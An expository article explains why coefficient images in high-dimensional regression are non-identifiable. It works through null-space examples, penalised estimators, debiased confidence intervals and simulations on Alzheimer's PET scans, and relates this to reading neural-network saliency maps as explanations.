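# Non-identifiable coefficient images in high-dimensional regression, and whether neural network saliency maps can be read as explanations

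## Coefficient images, saliency maps and identifiability

A coefficient image shows the coefficients of a linear regression on images, one per pixel, as a picture the same size as the input images. A saliency map is the corresponding picture for a neural network. It gives each pixel of one input a score meant to express how much that pixel mattered to the network's output. People tend to read both as heat maps whose bright areas show where the relevant information is.

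This reading of coefficient images has an old statistical problem. When each image has more pixels than there are images in the dataset, many very different coefficient images fit the data equally well, and the choice among them depends on something other than the data. Saliency maps raise the same concern, because the simplest saliency map of the simplest model is a coefficient image.

### Regressing a number on an image

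Happ, Greven and Schmid (2017), in *The Impact of Model Assumptions in Scalar-on-Image Regression*, analysed brain scans of 754 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease. Each scan is an FDG-PET image, which measures how much glucose the brain takes up at each point, cut down to 64 × 64 pixels. The number to predict is the person's score on ADAS-Cog, a standard cognitive test that runs from 0 to 70, with higher scores for worse cognition. (The actual analysis used the square root of the score and also included age, gender and years of education. The formulas here leave those out.)

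With n people and p pixels, the model is

yᵢ = xᵢ₁β₁ + xᵢ₂β₂ + … + xᵢₚβₚ + εᵢ, for i = 1, …, n,

or y = Xβ + ε for short. Row i of the matrix X is the scan of person i, written out as one long line of p numbers, and ε is noise. Here n is 754 and p is 4,096. Put the 4,096 coefficients back into a 64 × 64 grid and the result is the coefficient image.

A negative coefficient at some pixel means that lower glucose uptake there goes with a worse score, among people whose scans agree at every other pixel. This condition separates the regression from the more common pixelwise brain maps, which come from fitting a separate small model at each pixel without using the others. It also makes the coefficients hard to estimate, since no two people in the study have scans that differ at only one pixel. The problem is worse in functional MRI. *Total variation regularization for fMRI-based prediction of behaviour*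 (Michel, Gramfort and colleagues, 2011) gives typical sizes of a thousand to a hundred thousand voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and ten to a hundred images.

### Identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if each of its values produces a different distribution of the data. If two values produce the same distribution, no amount of such data can distinguish them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined "identifiability" in 1949 to separate limits on inference that remain even with infinitely many observations from the uncertainty of a finite sample. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe this as the difference between "what" one can learn from data and "how" to learn it.

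In *Estimation in high-dimensional linear models with deterministic design matrices*, Shao and Deng (2012) turn this into a condition on X. For the regression above, the coefficient image β is identifiable if Xβ₁ = Xβ₂ implies β₁ = β₂ for any two candidates β₁ and β₂ that the analyst is prepared to consider. With 4,096 pixels, 754 scans and no restriction on the candidates, the condition fails, because some non-zero patterns (those in the null space of X) can be added to β without changing any prediction on these scans. Bühlmann (2012), in *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models*, makes the same point about any fixed set of inputs with p larger than n. Testing the same 754 people repeatedly would average away the noise in their scores and determine the 754 numbers in Xβ, but β would still not be identifiable.

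The argument so far treats the scans as fixed, which Shao and Deng carefully distinguish from treating them as random draws from a population. In the random case, the population determines β = cov(x)⁻¹ cov(x, y), provided the covariance matrix of the pixels has an inverse. It has no inverse if, for example, a pixel is black in every scan. A coefficient image can therefore be identifiable from unlimited new patients even when it is not identifiable from the scans in hand. An analyst with 754 scans can identify β only by assuming something about it.

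Observations can still narrow down the value of a non-identifiable quantity. Basse and Bojinov call the set of all values compatible with the observations the identification region. This region is a single point if the quantity is identifiable. Otherwise it may be a range, a line, or all possible values.

### A unique estimate of something the data do not determine

Software still returns a single coefficient image because the analyst has added a penalty (a term in the fitting criterion that favours some coefficients over others) or has restricted β in some other way.

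Suppose, for example, that the data consist of one image with two pixels, of values 1 and 2, and a noiseless score of 2. Every pair of coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Each of the common methods then produces one pair, with any penalty set so weak that the fit stays essentially exact.

- Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which favours many small values spread over many pixels. It returns (0.4, 0.8).
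- The lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which favours setting most coefficients to exactly zero. It returns (0, 1).
- Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours flat patches with sharp edges. It returns (⅔, ⅔). The fused lasso combines this penalty with the lasso's.
- Principal component regression has no penalty term, and instead builds β out of the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the images. With one image, and leaving out the usual subtraction of the mean, the only pattern available is the image itself, so it returns (0.4, 0.8) again.

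All four predict a score of exactly 2. The lasso answer implies that only the second pixel matters, while the total variation answer implies that both matter equally.

Each method here has exactly one solution because of the criterion it uses. For ridge regression, this is true for any data, provided the penalty is not zero. For the lasso, it depends on the inputs. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) begins with a standard reason to distrust unpenalised regression when p exceeds n, which is that some variable always has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another. In the two-pixel example, both (0.4, 0.8) and (−2, 2) fit. Even when the lasso has more than one solution at the same penalty strength, no variable has a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in another. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the lasso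 has a single solution with probability one, however large p is.

The guarantee does not cover discrete inputs. Tibshirani gives an example with 5 observations and 10 variables in which two algorithms minimise the same criterion but return different solutions, one using four variables and the other three. This can matter for images, because their pixel values are usually stored as whole numbers. Ali and Tibshirani (2018), in *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, extend the guarantee to a wide family of penalties, including the form of total variation that sums absolute differences between neighbours.

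Such theorems guarantee that two analysts who use the same data, penalty and penalty strength will get the same coefficient image. They don't guarantee that the image resembles the β behind the data, and an analyst who switches to another penalty will get a different image, which is also unique for that penalty. Papers sometimes describe a penalised model as "identifiable", which is fair if it means identifiable given the assumption built into the penalty.

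The data can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong. If β really needs fifty principal components and the analyst allows five, the predictions may be visibly poor. But Basse and Bojinov also describe assumptions that are "a priori irrefutable", meaning that they exclude no possible observation. Reading the ridge answer as the truth relies on one such assumption, that the real coefficient image has the smallest sum of squares of all those that give the same predictions. Some coefficient image satisfies this for any set of predictions, so no scores for these scans could count against the assumption.

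### Saliency maps and the gradient of a linear model

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class, and the score is a complicated non-linear function S(x) of the pixels x. There is no list of 4,096 coefficients to display. An attribution method is a rule that turns the network and one input image into a map anyway. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* covers the methods that come up most often, apart from gradient times input, which it only names:

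- The input gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, that is, how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.
- Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image, often a plain grey or black one, to the actual image, and multiplies by the difference between the two.
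- SHAP divides the difference between the output and a reference output among the pixels or patches, according to the average effect of adding each one to combinations of the others.
- LIME hides random parts of the image, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear regression to the results.
- Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients, adds them up, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result into a coarse map.

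The linear model f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + b has derivative βⱼ with respect to pixel j at every input. Its gradient saliency map is therefore its coefficient image, and everything above about ridge, lasso and the two-pixel example applies to the map unchanged.

The analogy with regression is exact for linear models. For other networks it is a starting point, because it holds only locally. Near a given image x₀, the score is approximately wᵀx + b, where w is the gradient at x₀, so the gradient map is the coefficient image of the linear model that best approximates the network near x₀. A different input has a different map, and each approximation may hold only very close to its input. For example, a unit that outputs 1 − x₁ − x₂ when this is positive, and zero otherwise, has a gradient of zero at x₁ = x₂ = 1, although these two inputs reduced its output to zero.

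### What a map may be asked to explain

Suppose the map shows the ridge coefficients, 0.4 and 0.8. It describes the fitted model perfectly. If a hospital uses that model, these coefficients determine how its output responds to a change in either pixel, and someone debugging or auditing the system may need nothing more.

The map does not describe all the models that fit equally well. In the example, β₁ can be any number, and the perfect fits share only the constraint β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The paper *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) notes that a variable can be important to one model without being important in general. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure importance across many models. For each model, they divide the expected loss when a variable is scrambled by the expected loss when it is intact. A ratio of 1 means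 that the model does not rely on the variable. They then report the lowest and highest ratios among all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If the lowest ratio is high, every good model in the class relies on the variable. If the highest ratio is close to 1, none of them relies on it much.

Most people who look at a brain map want to learn about the disease. This requires further assumptions, for instance that the true relation is close to some model in the class, and that the people scanned resemble the people of interest. Fisher and colleagues say openly that they hope some well-performing model relies on the variable as much as the data-generating process does, in which case their range contains the true value. Considering all good models instead of one makes this more plausible, but the fit cannot confirm it.

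### The Rashomon set

The idea of studying all the good models together goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman (2001) gave the name "Rashomon Effect" to cases where many different descriptions in a class of functions reach about the same minimum error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman's main illustration was choosing the best five predictors out of thirty. There are about 140,000 ways to do this, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within one per cent of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations with almost no variables in common. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

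The Rashomon set makes this precise. Fix a class of models F, a measure of loss L and a tolerance ε. The set consists of every model f in F with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where f* is the best model in the class, or in the version of Fisher and colleagues any reference model the analyst cares to name. The size of the set depends on all three choices, so a statement such as "all good models use this region" always carries a silent "in this class, at this tolerance".

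Non-identifiability and a large Rashomon set are related but distinct. If β is non-identifiable, the set is large even at a tolerance of zero, since many coefficient images have exactly equal loss. But a Rashomon set can also be large when the best model is unique, if the loss rises slowly around that model or has many separate low points, so that distant models are nearly as good. Breiman got 32 different pictures from a network with only three input variables, so this does not require more variables than observations. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that when many models are equally good, the analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data, and so cannot infer nature's mechanism from a good fit.

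### Two sources of disagreement

Two saliency maps of the same image can differ because they come from different models or from different attribution methods. Studies of "disagreeing explanations" may concern either, and the remedies are largely unrelated.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, train pools of 100 networks that differ only in a source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. Using each of four attribution methods, they compare the maps of two networks that assign the same class to the same input. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also varies the model and keeps the method fixed, using SHAP. When two models make the same prediction, it counts their attributions as substantially disagreeing if the rank correlation between them is below 0.5. Other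 work, which Apicella and colleagues review separately, compares explanations of a single trained model from different methods, such as LIME and SHAP.

In the two-pixel example, the map can change with the method or with the model. For the ridge model, the input gradient gives (0.4, 0.8), while gradient times input gives (0.4, 1.6) because the second pixel has the value 2. Both are correct, but the first measures sensitivity to a change in a pixel and the second measures what the pixel contributed to this particular score. A user who knows which of these they want can choose between them. If the method stays the gradient but the model changes from ridge to lasso, the map changes from (0.4, 0.8) to (0, 1). A better attribution method would not remove this difference, because each map is already exactly right about its own model.

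## Why more pixels than samples leave the coefficient image undetermined

Suppose two images of three pixels each, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), both have a score of 1 and no noise. A coefficient image (β₁, β₂, β₃) fits them perfectly if β₁ + β₂ = 1 and β₂ + β₃ = 1. These two equations can't determine three unknowns, so the solutions form a line, (t, 1 − t, t), where t can be any number.

The coefficients are undetermined because the middle pixel equals the sum of the outer two in both images. Giving weight to the middle pixel therefore has the same effect as giving that weight to each of the outer pixels. Whenever there are more pixels than images, some linear relation of this kind must hold among the pixels.

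### The null space and the row space

Moving along the line of solutions means adding multiples of v = (1, −1, 1). This pattern has a product of zero with both images, so Xv = 0. For any coefficient image β it follows that

X(β + v) = Xβ + Xv = Xβ.

The patterns v with Xv = 0 make up the null space of X. Its dimension is p minus the rank of X, and the rank cannot exceed the number of images n, so the dimension is at least p − n. In the example this is 3 − 2 = 1. For the 754 Alzheimer's scans with 4,096 pixels, it is at least 3,342. Subtracting the average scan from each scan, as most software does, raises this minimum to 3,343.

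The row space contains all weighted sums of the observed images. Every coefficient image splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a null-space part at right angles to it, and the predictions on X depend only on the row-space part. Shao and Deng show that a weighted combination of coefficients is estimable only if it does not depend on the null-space part. In the example, β₁ + β₂ and β₂ + β₃ meet this condition, as does anything computed from them, such as their difference β₁ − β₃. None of the three coefficients meets it alone.

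Four of the perfect fits are worth comparing:

| Coefficient image | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Sum of jumps between neighbours | Prediction for (1, 2, 1) | Prediction for (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0), the sparsest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (⅓, ⅔, ⅓), the smallest | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | ⅓ |
| (½, ½, ½), the flattest | 3/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 2 | ½ |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

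All four coefficient images give the same prediction for the new image (1, 2, 1), because it is the sum of the two old images and so lies in the row space. Their predictions differ for (1, 0, 0), which lies outside the row space because its middle pixel is not the sum of the outer two.

Shao and Deng prove that β is identifiable exactly when some known function computes its null-space part from its row-space part. The data determine the row-space part but not the function, so an analyst who wants a single answer has to choose the function. One option is a function that always returns zero for the null-space part.

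### What the common methods return

Among all perfect fits, the one with the smallest sum of squares is

β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

provided XXᵀ has an inverse. In the example this gives (⅓, ⅔, ⅓). The formula multiplies Xᵀ by a list of n numbers, so its result is a weighted sum of the images (here one third of each), and hence lies in the row space. Any other perfect fit adds a null-space pattern at right angles to it, which can only increase the sum of squares.

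Schaeffer, Chueh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, prove that three popular methods always return coefficient images orthogonal to the null space:

- For ridge regression, split β into its two parts. The null-space part has no effect on the fit, but its squares add to the penalty, so the minimum always sets it to zero. If the ridge criterion is the squared error plus λ times the sum of squares, the example gives (1, 2, 1)/(3 + λ), which has the same shape at every penalty strength.
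- Principal component regression builds β out of the patterns along which the images vary, and all of these are at right angles to the null space.
- Partial least squares also uses a few patterns, but chooses them for their covariance with the scores. Each pattern is again a weighted sum of images.

Without mean subtraction, both component methods reach (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) here with just one component. The three methods agree because they share a restriction, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result. They would still agree on it if the true coefficients were (1, 0, 1).

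A ridge map of brain scans is therefore a weighted sum of the scans (or of their differences from the average scan), and it may show anatomical-looking structure for that reason alone. It can also put weight on pixels that have no effect. If the true image were (1, 0, 0), the two scores would be 1 and 0, and ridge with a very weak penalty would return (⅔, ⅓, −⅓). The third pixel gets a negative coefficient although its true coefficient is zero. Bühlmann calls this the projection bias of ridge regression and corrects for it with a first estimate from the lasso, which adds the lasso's own assumptions.

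The lasso and the fused lasso need not return images orthogonal to the null space, because their penalties depend on absolute values, and adding a null-space pattern can lower a sum of absolute values. For example, subtracting a third of v from (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) gives (0, 1, 0) and lowers the sum from 4/3 to 1, so the lasso with a weak penalty returns (0, 1, 0). A penalty on jumps between neighbours leads to (½, ½, ½) instead.

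Schaeffer and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, provided the analyst chooses the penalty from prior knowledge, because a fused lasso can recover a flat or stepwise coefficient image that ridge cannot. Their battery examples support both the claim and the condition. In terms of the function above, the fused lasso fills in the null-space part by a different rule than ridge does, and whether that rule is better depends on the battery or brain being studied.

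### Why accuracy on new images rarely settles the matter

The natural response is to test the competing maps on images held out from the fitting. Suppose a new image x has the score y = xᵀβ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ² and is independent of x. An estimate β̂ then has an expected squared error of

σ² + (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β),

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the population of images (the covariance matrix, if the images have mean zero). The second term is the excess error, the part due to having the wrong coefficients. It weights each direction of error by how much the images vary in that direction. An error in a direction in which they hardly vary costs almost nothing, however large the error looks as a picture.

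Images have many such directions. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so if we multiply almost any image, pixel by pixel, by a pattern that alternates in sign, like (1, −1, 1, −1), the products add up to nearly zero. Two coefficient images can therefore differ by a large alternating pattern and still give nearly the same predictions across the population.

Suppose the true map is (0, 1, 0), the noise has variance 1, and new images vary along v with a standard deviation of 0.1 (measured along a unit vector, with normal distributions throughout). The flat map (½, ½, ½) differs from the true map by half of v, and its excess error is 0.0075, less than one per cent of the noise variance. An analyst comparing the two maps would need about 2,100 test images before the expected gap between their errors reached twice its standard error. If the images varied along v with a standard deviation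 of 1, about 30 would be enough. If they never varied along v, no number of test images could distinguish the maps.

Held-out accuracy can still rule out maps with the wrong row-space part, and it can detect null-space errors if the new images vary enough in those directions. The null space of 754 scans isn't the null space of the population, and a 755th scan will usually have some component in it. Images from a different scanner or group of patients may have a much larger component there, so two maps that have been equally accurate so far could differ in accuracy on those images. In the three-pixel example, a single noiseless score for (1, 0, 0) would determine all three coefficients.

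Adding images to the fit is a direct but slow way to shrink the null space. Each new image lowers its dimension by at most one, and not at all if the image is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Even after the null space is gone, noise remains a problem. Let u be a direction of length 1 and let d be the length of Xu, which is small if the images hardly vary along u. Ordinary least squares then estimates the coefficient along u with variance at least σ²/d², so the coefficient along an almost null direction is identifiable but very poorly estimated.

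For this reason Schaeffer and colleagues compare maps using a softened version of the null space. Given two maps A and B, they look for a pattern v that brings A + v close to B while changing A's predictions very little, by minimising

‖A − B + v‖² + γ‖Xv‖².

A very large γ forces v into the exact null space, while a smaller γ also allows nearly null directions. The choice of γ depends on how much change in prediction error is acceptable. The part of the difference that v removes has little effect on prediction. The data provide some evidence about the part that remains.

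### A unique lasso solution can still be wrong

With continuous inputs, the lasso almost always has exactly one solution, as reported in the first section. Tibshirani's argument starts from the fact that all lasso solutions for the same data and penalty strength make the same predictions on X. If two solutions made different predictions, their average would have a lower criterion than either. All solutions therefore have the same residuals, and only pixels whose product with these residuals reaches the maximum size λ can have non-zero coefficients. Two solutions could differ only if the columns of X for these pixels were linearly dependent, and the condition on their products would then require the columns to be aligned in a very particular way. Columns drawn from a continuous distribution have this alignment with probability zero.

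The columns of the three-pixel example also avoid it, so the lasso has one solution there for any scores and any positive λ. If the lasso minimizes half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and both scores equal 1, that solution is (0, 1 − λ/2, 0) for λ below 2.

Now suppose the true image is (1, 0, 1). The scores are still 1 and 1, so the lasso returns the same unique answer. Its only non-zero coefficient is at the one pixel whose true coefficient is zero.

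By the same theory, a unique lasso solution has at most n non-zero coefficients, where n is the number of samples. A lasso map from 754 scans can then highlight at most 754 of the 4,096 pixels, even if the true coefficient image has two thousand non-zero pixels.

A further weakness of penalties on differences between neighbours is that they may not give a unique solution. Ali and Tibshirani point out that no solution can be unique if some non-zero pattern lies in the null space of X and adding it leaves the penalty unchanged. Suppose an analyst centres every scan so that its pixels average zero. A constant image then has a product of zero with every scan, and it has no jumps between neighbours. With a pure total variation penalty, adding any constant to the whole coefficient image would therefore change neither the fit nor the penalty, but it might change a region from positive to negative.

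### When the lasso recovers a sparse truth

The lasso can still find the true coefficient image from fewer samples than pixels if few of the coefficients are non-zero and the pixels are not too closely related. Bühlmann sets out what each kind of success requires.

The lasso needs weaker conditions to predict well than to estimate coefficients accurately, and it needs the strongest conditions to find exactly the right set of pixels. If the sum of absolute coefficients is small enough relative to the sample size, the lasso predicts well on the observed images however the pixels relate to one another, as long as they are on a common scale. It may therefore predict well even when there is no guarantee that its map shows accurate coefficients or the right pixels.

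*Accurate coefficients.* The standard requirement is the restricted eigenvalue condition, which van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, compare with its many relatives. Let S be the set of pixels with non-zero true coefficients. Consider every error pattern δ whose absolute values outside S add up to at most L times those inside S. The condition holds if

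δᵀΣδ / (sum of squares of δ inside S)

stays above some positive number for all of these patterns. For a fixed set of images, Σ here is XᵀX/n.

The condition can hold only because it restricts δ. When p exceeds n, some nonzero δ always has δᵀΣδ = 0, so a condition on every δ would fail. The lasso keeps the sum of the coefficients' absolute values low, which excludes errors that put most of their weight on irrelevant pixels. If every remaining error changes the predictions noticeably, a model that predicts well must also have coefficients close to the true ones.

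In the example, the only pattern to check is v = (1, −1, 1). If the truth is (0, 1, 0), v has an absolute weight of 1 on the relevant pixel and 2 on the others. Theory for noiseless data uses L = 1, which excludes v, so the condition holds. Proofs for noisy data often use L = 3, which includes v, so the guarantee is lost. If the truth is (1, 0, 1), v has an absolute weight of 2 on the relevant pixels and 1 on the other, so the condition fails for both values of L.

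To select the right set of pixels, the lasso needs the irrepresentable condition: when we regress each irrelevant pixel on all the relevant ones, without an intercept, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to less than 1. When the truth is (0, 1, 0), regressing either outer pixel on the middle one gives a coefficient of ½, so the condition holds. When the truth is (1, 0, 1), the middle pixel is exactly the sum of the outer two, so the coefficients are 1 and 1. Their sum is 2 and the condition fails, as the lasso's wrong answer suggested.

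The non-zero coefficients must also be large enough to stand out from the noise. Bühlmann calls both requirements "restrictive and non-checkable", but also essentially necessary. They are hard to check because they depend on S, which the analyst is trying to find. Under weaker conditions on the images, but still with large enough coefficients, the chosen set is likely to contain the right pixels along with some wrong ones, so he suggests reading the second "S" in lasso as "screening" instead of "selection".

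### The special difficulty of neighbouring pixels

van de Geer and Bühlmann argue that restricted eigenvalue conditions, and the slightly weaker compatibility condition, hold for a fairly general class of inputs. High-resolution images are a hard case, though, because adjacent pixels are close to being copies of each other.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.99, and only the first is relevant. Moving one unit of coefficient from the first to the second changes the predictions by an amount with variance 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. The restricted eigenvalue condition covers this error, so its constant is at most 0.02, compared with 1 for uncorrelated pixels. For a single relevant pixel, the usual bound on the total coefficient error has this constant in its denominator, so the bound is at least fifty times looser. The lasso may do better than this bound,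 but it isn't guaranteed to.

The irrepresentable condition can also fail. One example is three pixels in a row, again with variance 1, where the outer two are relevant and correlate 0.95 with the middle pixel and 0.85 with each other. Regressing the middle pixel on the outer two gives coefficients that add up to 1.9/1.85, or about 1.03, just over the limit of 1. A finer scan of the same brain would raise the correlations further, so better resolution can make the coefficient image harder to recover.

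### What confidence intervals add

A confidence interval for each pixel would be more informative than a bare map. The lasso doesn't provide one directly, because it shrinks coefficients and its sampling distribution is difficult to work with. van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, analyse a correction now known as the debiased or desparsified lasso:

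b = β̂ + ΘXᵀ(y − Xβ̂)/n.

It starts from the lasso estimate β̂ and adds back some of what the residuals still contain. The matrix Θ stands in for the inverse of XᵀX/n, which does not exist when p exceeds n. To build it, they run a separate lasso regression of each pixel on all the others. The 95 per cent interval for pixel j is then

bⱼ ± 1.96 σ √(Mⱼⱼ/n), where M = Θ(XᵀX/n)Θᵀ.

If the assumptions hold, the interval covers the true coefficient about 95 per cent of the time in large samples, whether that coefficient is large, small or zero. Ordinary lasso output has no such coverage guarantee. The analyst also no longer has to assume that the non-zero coefficients are large.

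The assumptions are hard to meet with images. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ must be bounded away from zero, so images in the population must vary appreciably in every direction. Each row of Σ⁻¹ must have few non-zero entries. The number of relevant pixels must also be small compared with √n / log p, which is about 3.3 for 754 scans of 4,096 pixels. This is an asymptotic condition, so 3.3 isn't a cut-off, but a brain region covering hundreds of pixels is clearly far above it. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, a 2026 review and replication of a closely related method, lists the same sparsity requirement and adds an upper bound on the eigenvalues of Σ. That bound is also hard to meet when most pixels brighten and darken together.

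The three-pixel example shows why the method needs such assumptions. The correction uses the residuals, which an error in the null space doesn't change. The coefficient images (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) give the same scores, so the method produces the same intervals whichever is true. With little noise, the interval for β₁ is too narrow to contain both 0 and 1. Assuming that the true image is sparse allows the method to disregard (1, 0, 1).

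Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, observe that debiased intervals often fail to contain the lasso estimates they started from. An analyst who shows a lasso map with debiased intervals is therefore showing two different estimates. Harris and Breheny propose intervals that stay closer to the lasso, but their coverage is correct only on average across coefficients, which guarantees less about any particular pixel.

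Chevalier, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) abandon inference on single pixels in *Spatially relaxed inference on high-dimensional linear models*. They consider accurate intervals for individual coefficients impossible when pixels far outnumber samples and are strongly correlated, and they argue that singling out one of several nearly identical pixels would be meaningless or even misleading. Testing thousands of pixels separately also makes real effects much harder to detect, because the simplest correction multiplies every p-value by the number of pixels.

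Their alternative tolerates location errors up to a distance δ and controls the probability of making any false discovery further than δ from every truly relevant pixel. The method groups neighbouring pixels into clusters, applies the desparsified lasso to the cluster averages, repeats this with different clusterings and combines the results. *Statistical Inference with Ensemble of Clustered Desparsified Lasso* (2018) introduced the repetition to make the findings depend less on any one clustering. The guarantee assumes that pixels within δ of each other are not negatively correlated and do not have true coefficients of opposite sign.

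Clustering also fills in the null-space component of the solution. In the three-pixel example, averaging the first two pixels and keeping the third separate leaves two equations in two unknowns. Assigning each cluster's coefficient back to its pixels gives (½, ½, ½). Grouping the last two pixels instead gives the same answer, and the two clusterings would still agree if the true coefficients were (0, 1, 0). The tolerance δ changes the claim to "something within this neighbourhood matters", which can be true even when the coefficients inside the neighbourhood are wrong.

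### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analyst begins with a probability distribution for β and updates it with the data. Suppose that the prior is N(0, τ²I), so that the coefficients are independent with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the noise is normal with variance σ². The posterior covariance matrix is

(XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹.

If u is one of the unit-length patterns in the singular value decomposition of X, and ‖Xu‖ = d, then the posterior variance along u is 1/(d²/σ² + 1/τ²). In a null direction d = 0, so the posterior variance equals the prior variance, τ², and the mean stays at zero. The analyst therefore learns nothing about this part of the coefficient image, however precise the scores are.

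With τ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the three-pixel example has a posterior mean of about (0.33, 0.66, 0.33), which is the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². The standard deviation of the identified sum β₁ + β₂ falls from 1.41 before the data to 0.10 after. For β₁ alone it falls only from 1 to 0.58, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.81 to 1.47. All four maps in the table have a first coefficient inside that range. Less noise would hardly narrow the interval, but starting with τ = 2 would make it about twice as wide.

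Ridge regression and this Bayesian model produce the same image, but the Bayesian posterior also shows how little evidence supports it. How accurately it shows this depends on the prior. For instance, a prior that makes neighbouring coefficients similar links the null-space part to the row-space part, so data about one also shift beliefs about the other. The posterior may then be much narrower in the null directions. All of that extra precision comes from the link, which plays the same role as Shao and Deng's function but with some uncertainty.

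Chen, Fang and Liu (2025) recall in *Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression* that the lasso solution is also the most probable β in a Bayesian model with independent Laplace priors, which have a sharp peak at zero. A lasso map has exact zeros because it shows only the peak of the posterior. In the noiseless example with a Laplace scale of 1, the peak is at (0, 1, 0), yet β₁ is positive with a probability of about 0.69, negative with a probability of about 0.31, and exactly zero with probability 0.

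Priors that give each coefficient a positive probability of being exactly zero avoid this problem, but they can produce intervals that miss the true value far too often. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, with 100 observations and 200 variables, the nominal 95 per cent interval for a coefficient contained the true value only 2.8 per cent of the time. To fix this, they add a residual correction like that of the debiased lasso to every posterior draw. They prove that the corrected intervals have the right coverage in large samples, again assuming that the true coefficients are sparse.

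## Simulations in which the true coefficient image is known

The algebra shows that a coefficient image can be badly wrong while its predictions are good, but not how wrong the maps become with real images and standard software. A researcher can measure this by taking real scans, inventing a coefficient image, calculating the scores it would produce, adding noise, and checking how well each method recovers the invented image.

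### Four coefficient images planted in real brain scans

Happ and colleagues did this with 250 or 500 of the PET scans from the Alzheimer's study. They planted four coefficient images in turn, each 64 × 64 pixels like the scans:

- The bumpy image has several high, clearly defined peaks.
- The principal-component image is a weighted sum of the first five principal components of the scans.
- The smooth image consists of three bell-shaped hills.
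- The sparse image is zero almost everywhere, with two small spikes.

The standard deviation of the noiseless scores was either 4 times that of the noise or equal to it. Noise therefore made up about 6 per cent of the variance of the scores in the first case and half of it in the second. For each combination of planted image, sample size and noise level, they ran the simulation 100 times and fitted nine models:

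| Model | How it builds the coefficient image |
|---|---|
| Splines | A surface made of 15 × 15 overlapping smooth functions, with a penalty on roughness |
| FPCR | The same surface, restricted to a limited number of principal components |
| PCR2D | A weighted sum of up to 25 principal components of the scans |
| WCR | Wavelets (localised ripples of several sizes), restricted to principal components of the wavelets that vary most across scans |
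| WPLS | As WCR, but with partial least squares in place of principal components |
| WNET | Wavelets, with a penalty that combines ridge and lasso |
| GMRF | A Bayesian model whose prior centres each pixel on the average of its neighbours |
| GMRF2 | As GMRF, with a much more informative prior on the variances |
| SparseGMRF | As GMRF, with an on-off switch for each pixel that can set its coefficient to zero |

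### Two levels of assumption, and how to measure them

Happ and colleagues distinguish underlying assumptions from parametric ones. An underlying assumption is a general belief about the coefficient image, for instance that it is smooth, sparse, or a weighted sum of certain patterns. A parametric assumption is the specific restriction used to build that belief into a model, such as a penalty, a prior or a limit on the number of components. Splines and GMRF both assume smoothness, but Splines smooths the coefficients of its basis functions and GMRF smooths the pixels themselves, so GMRF leaves more fine detail.

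Their measures run from 0, when an image meets an assumption perfectly, to 1, when it doesn't meet it at all.

- *Smoothness* is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, divided by the largest value it could take for any image with the same sum of squares.
- *Sparsity* is one minus the Gini index of the absolute coefficients. Economists use the same index for the inequality of incomes. The measure is near 0 if a few pixels hold almost all the weight, and 1 if all pixels hold the same weight.
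- *Projection* is the share of the image's sum of squares that lies outside the span of the patterns a model can use.

For a model that selects variables, they also record the share of its coefficients that stay non-zero.

Here are the first three measures for the four perfect fits to the three-pixel example, with projection onto the row space:

| Coefficient image | Smoothness | Sparsity | Projection |
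|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The sparsity measure can't go below 0.33 with three pixels, but it can go almost to zero with 4,096. We can't choose between these rows by their scores. In a simulation, however, we can use the planted image's values to check whether a model's assumption was right.

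### Accurate predictions from inaccurate maps

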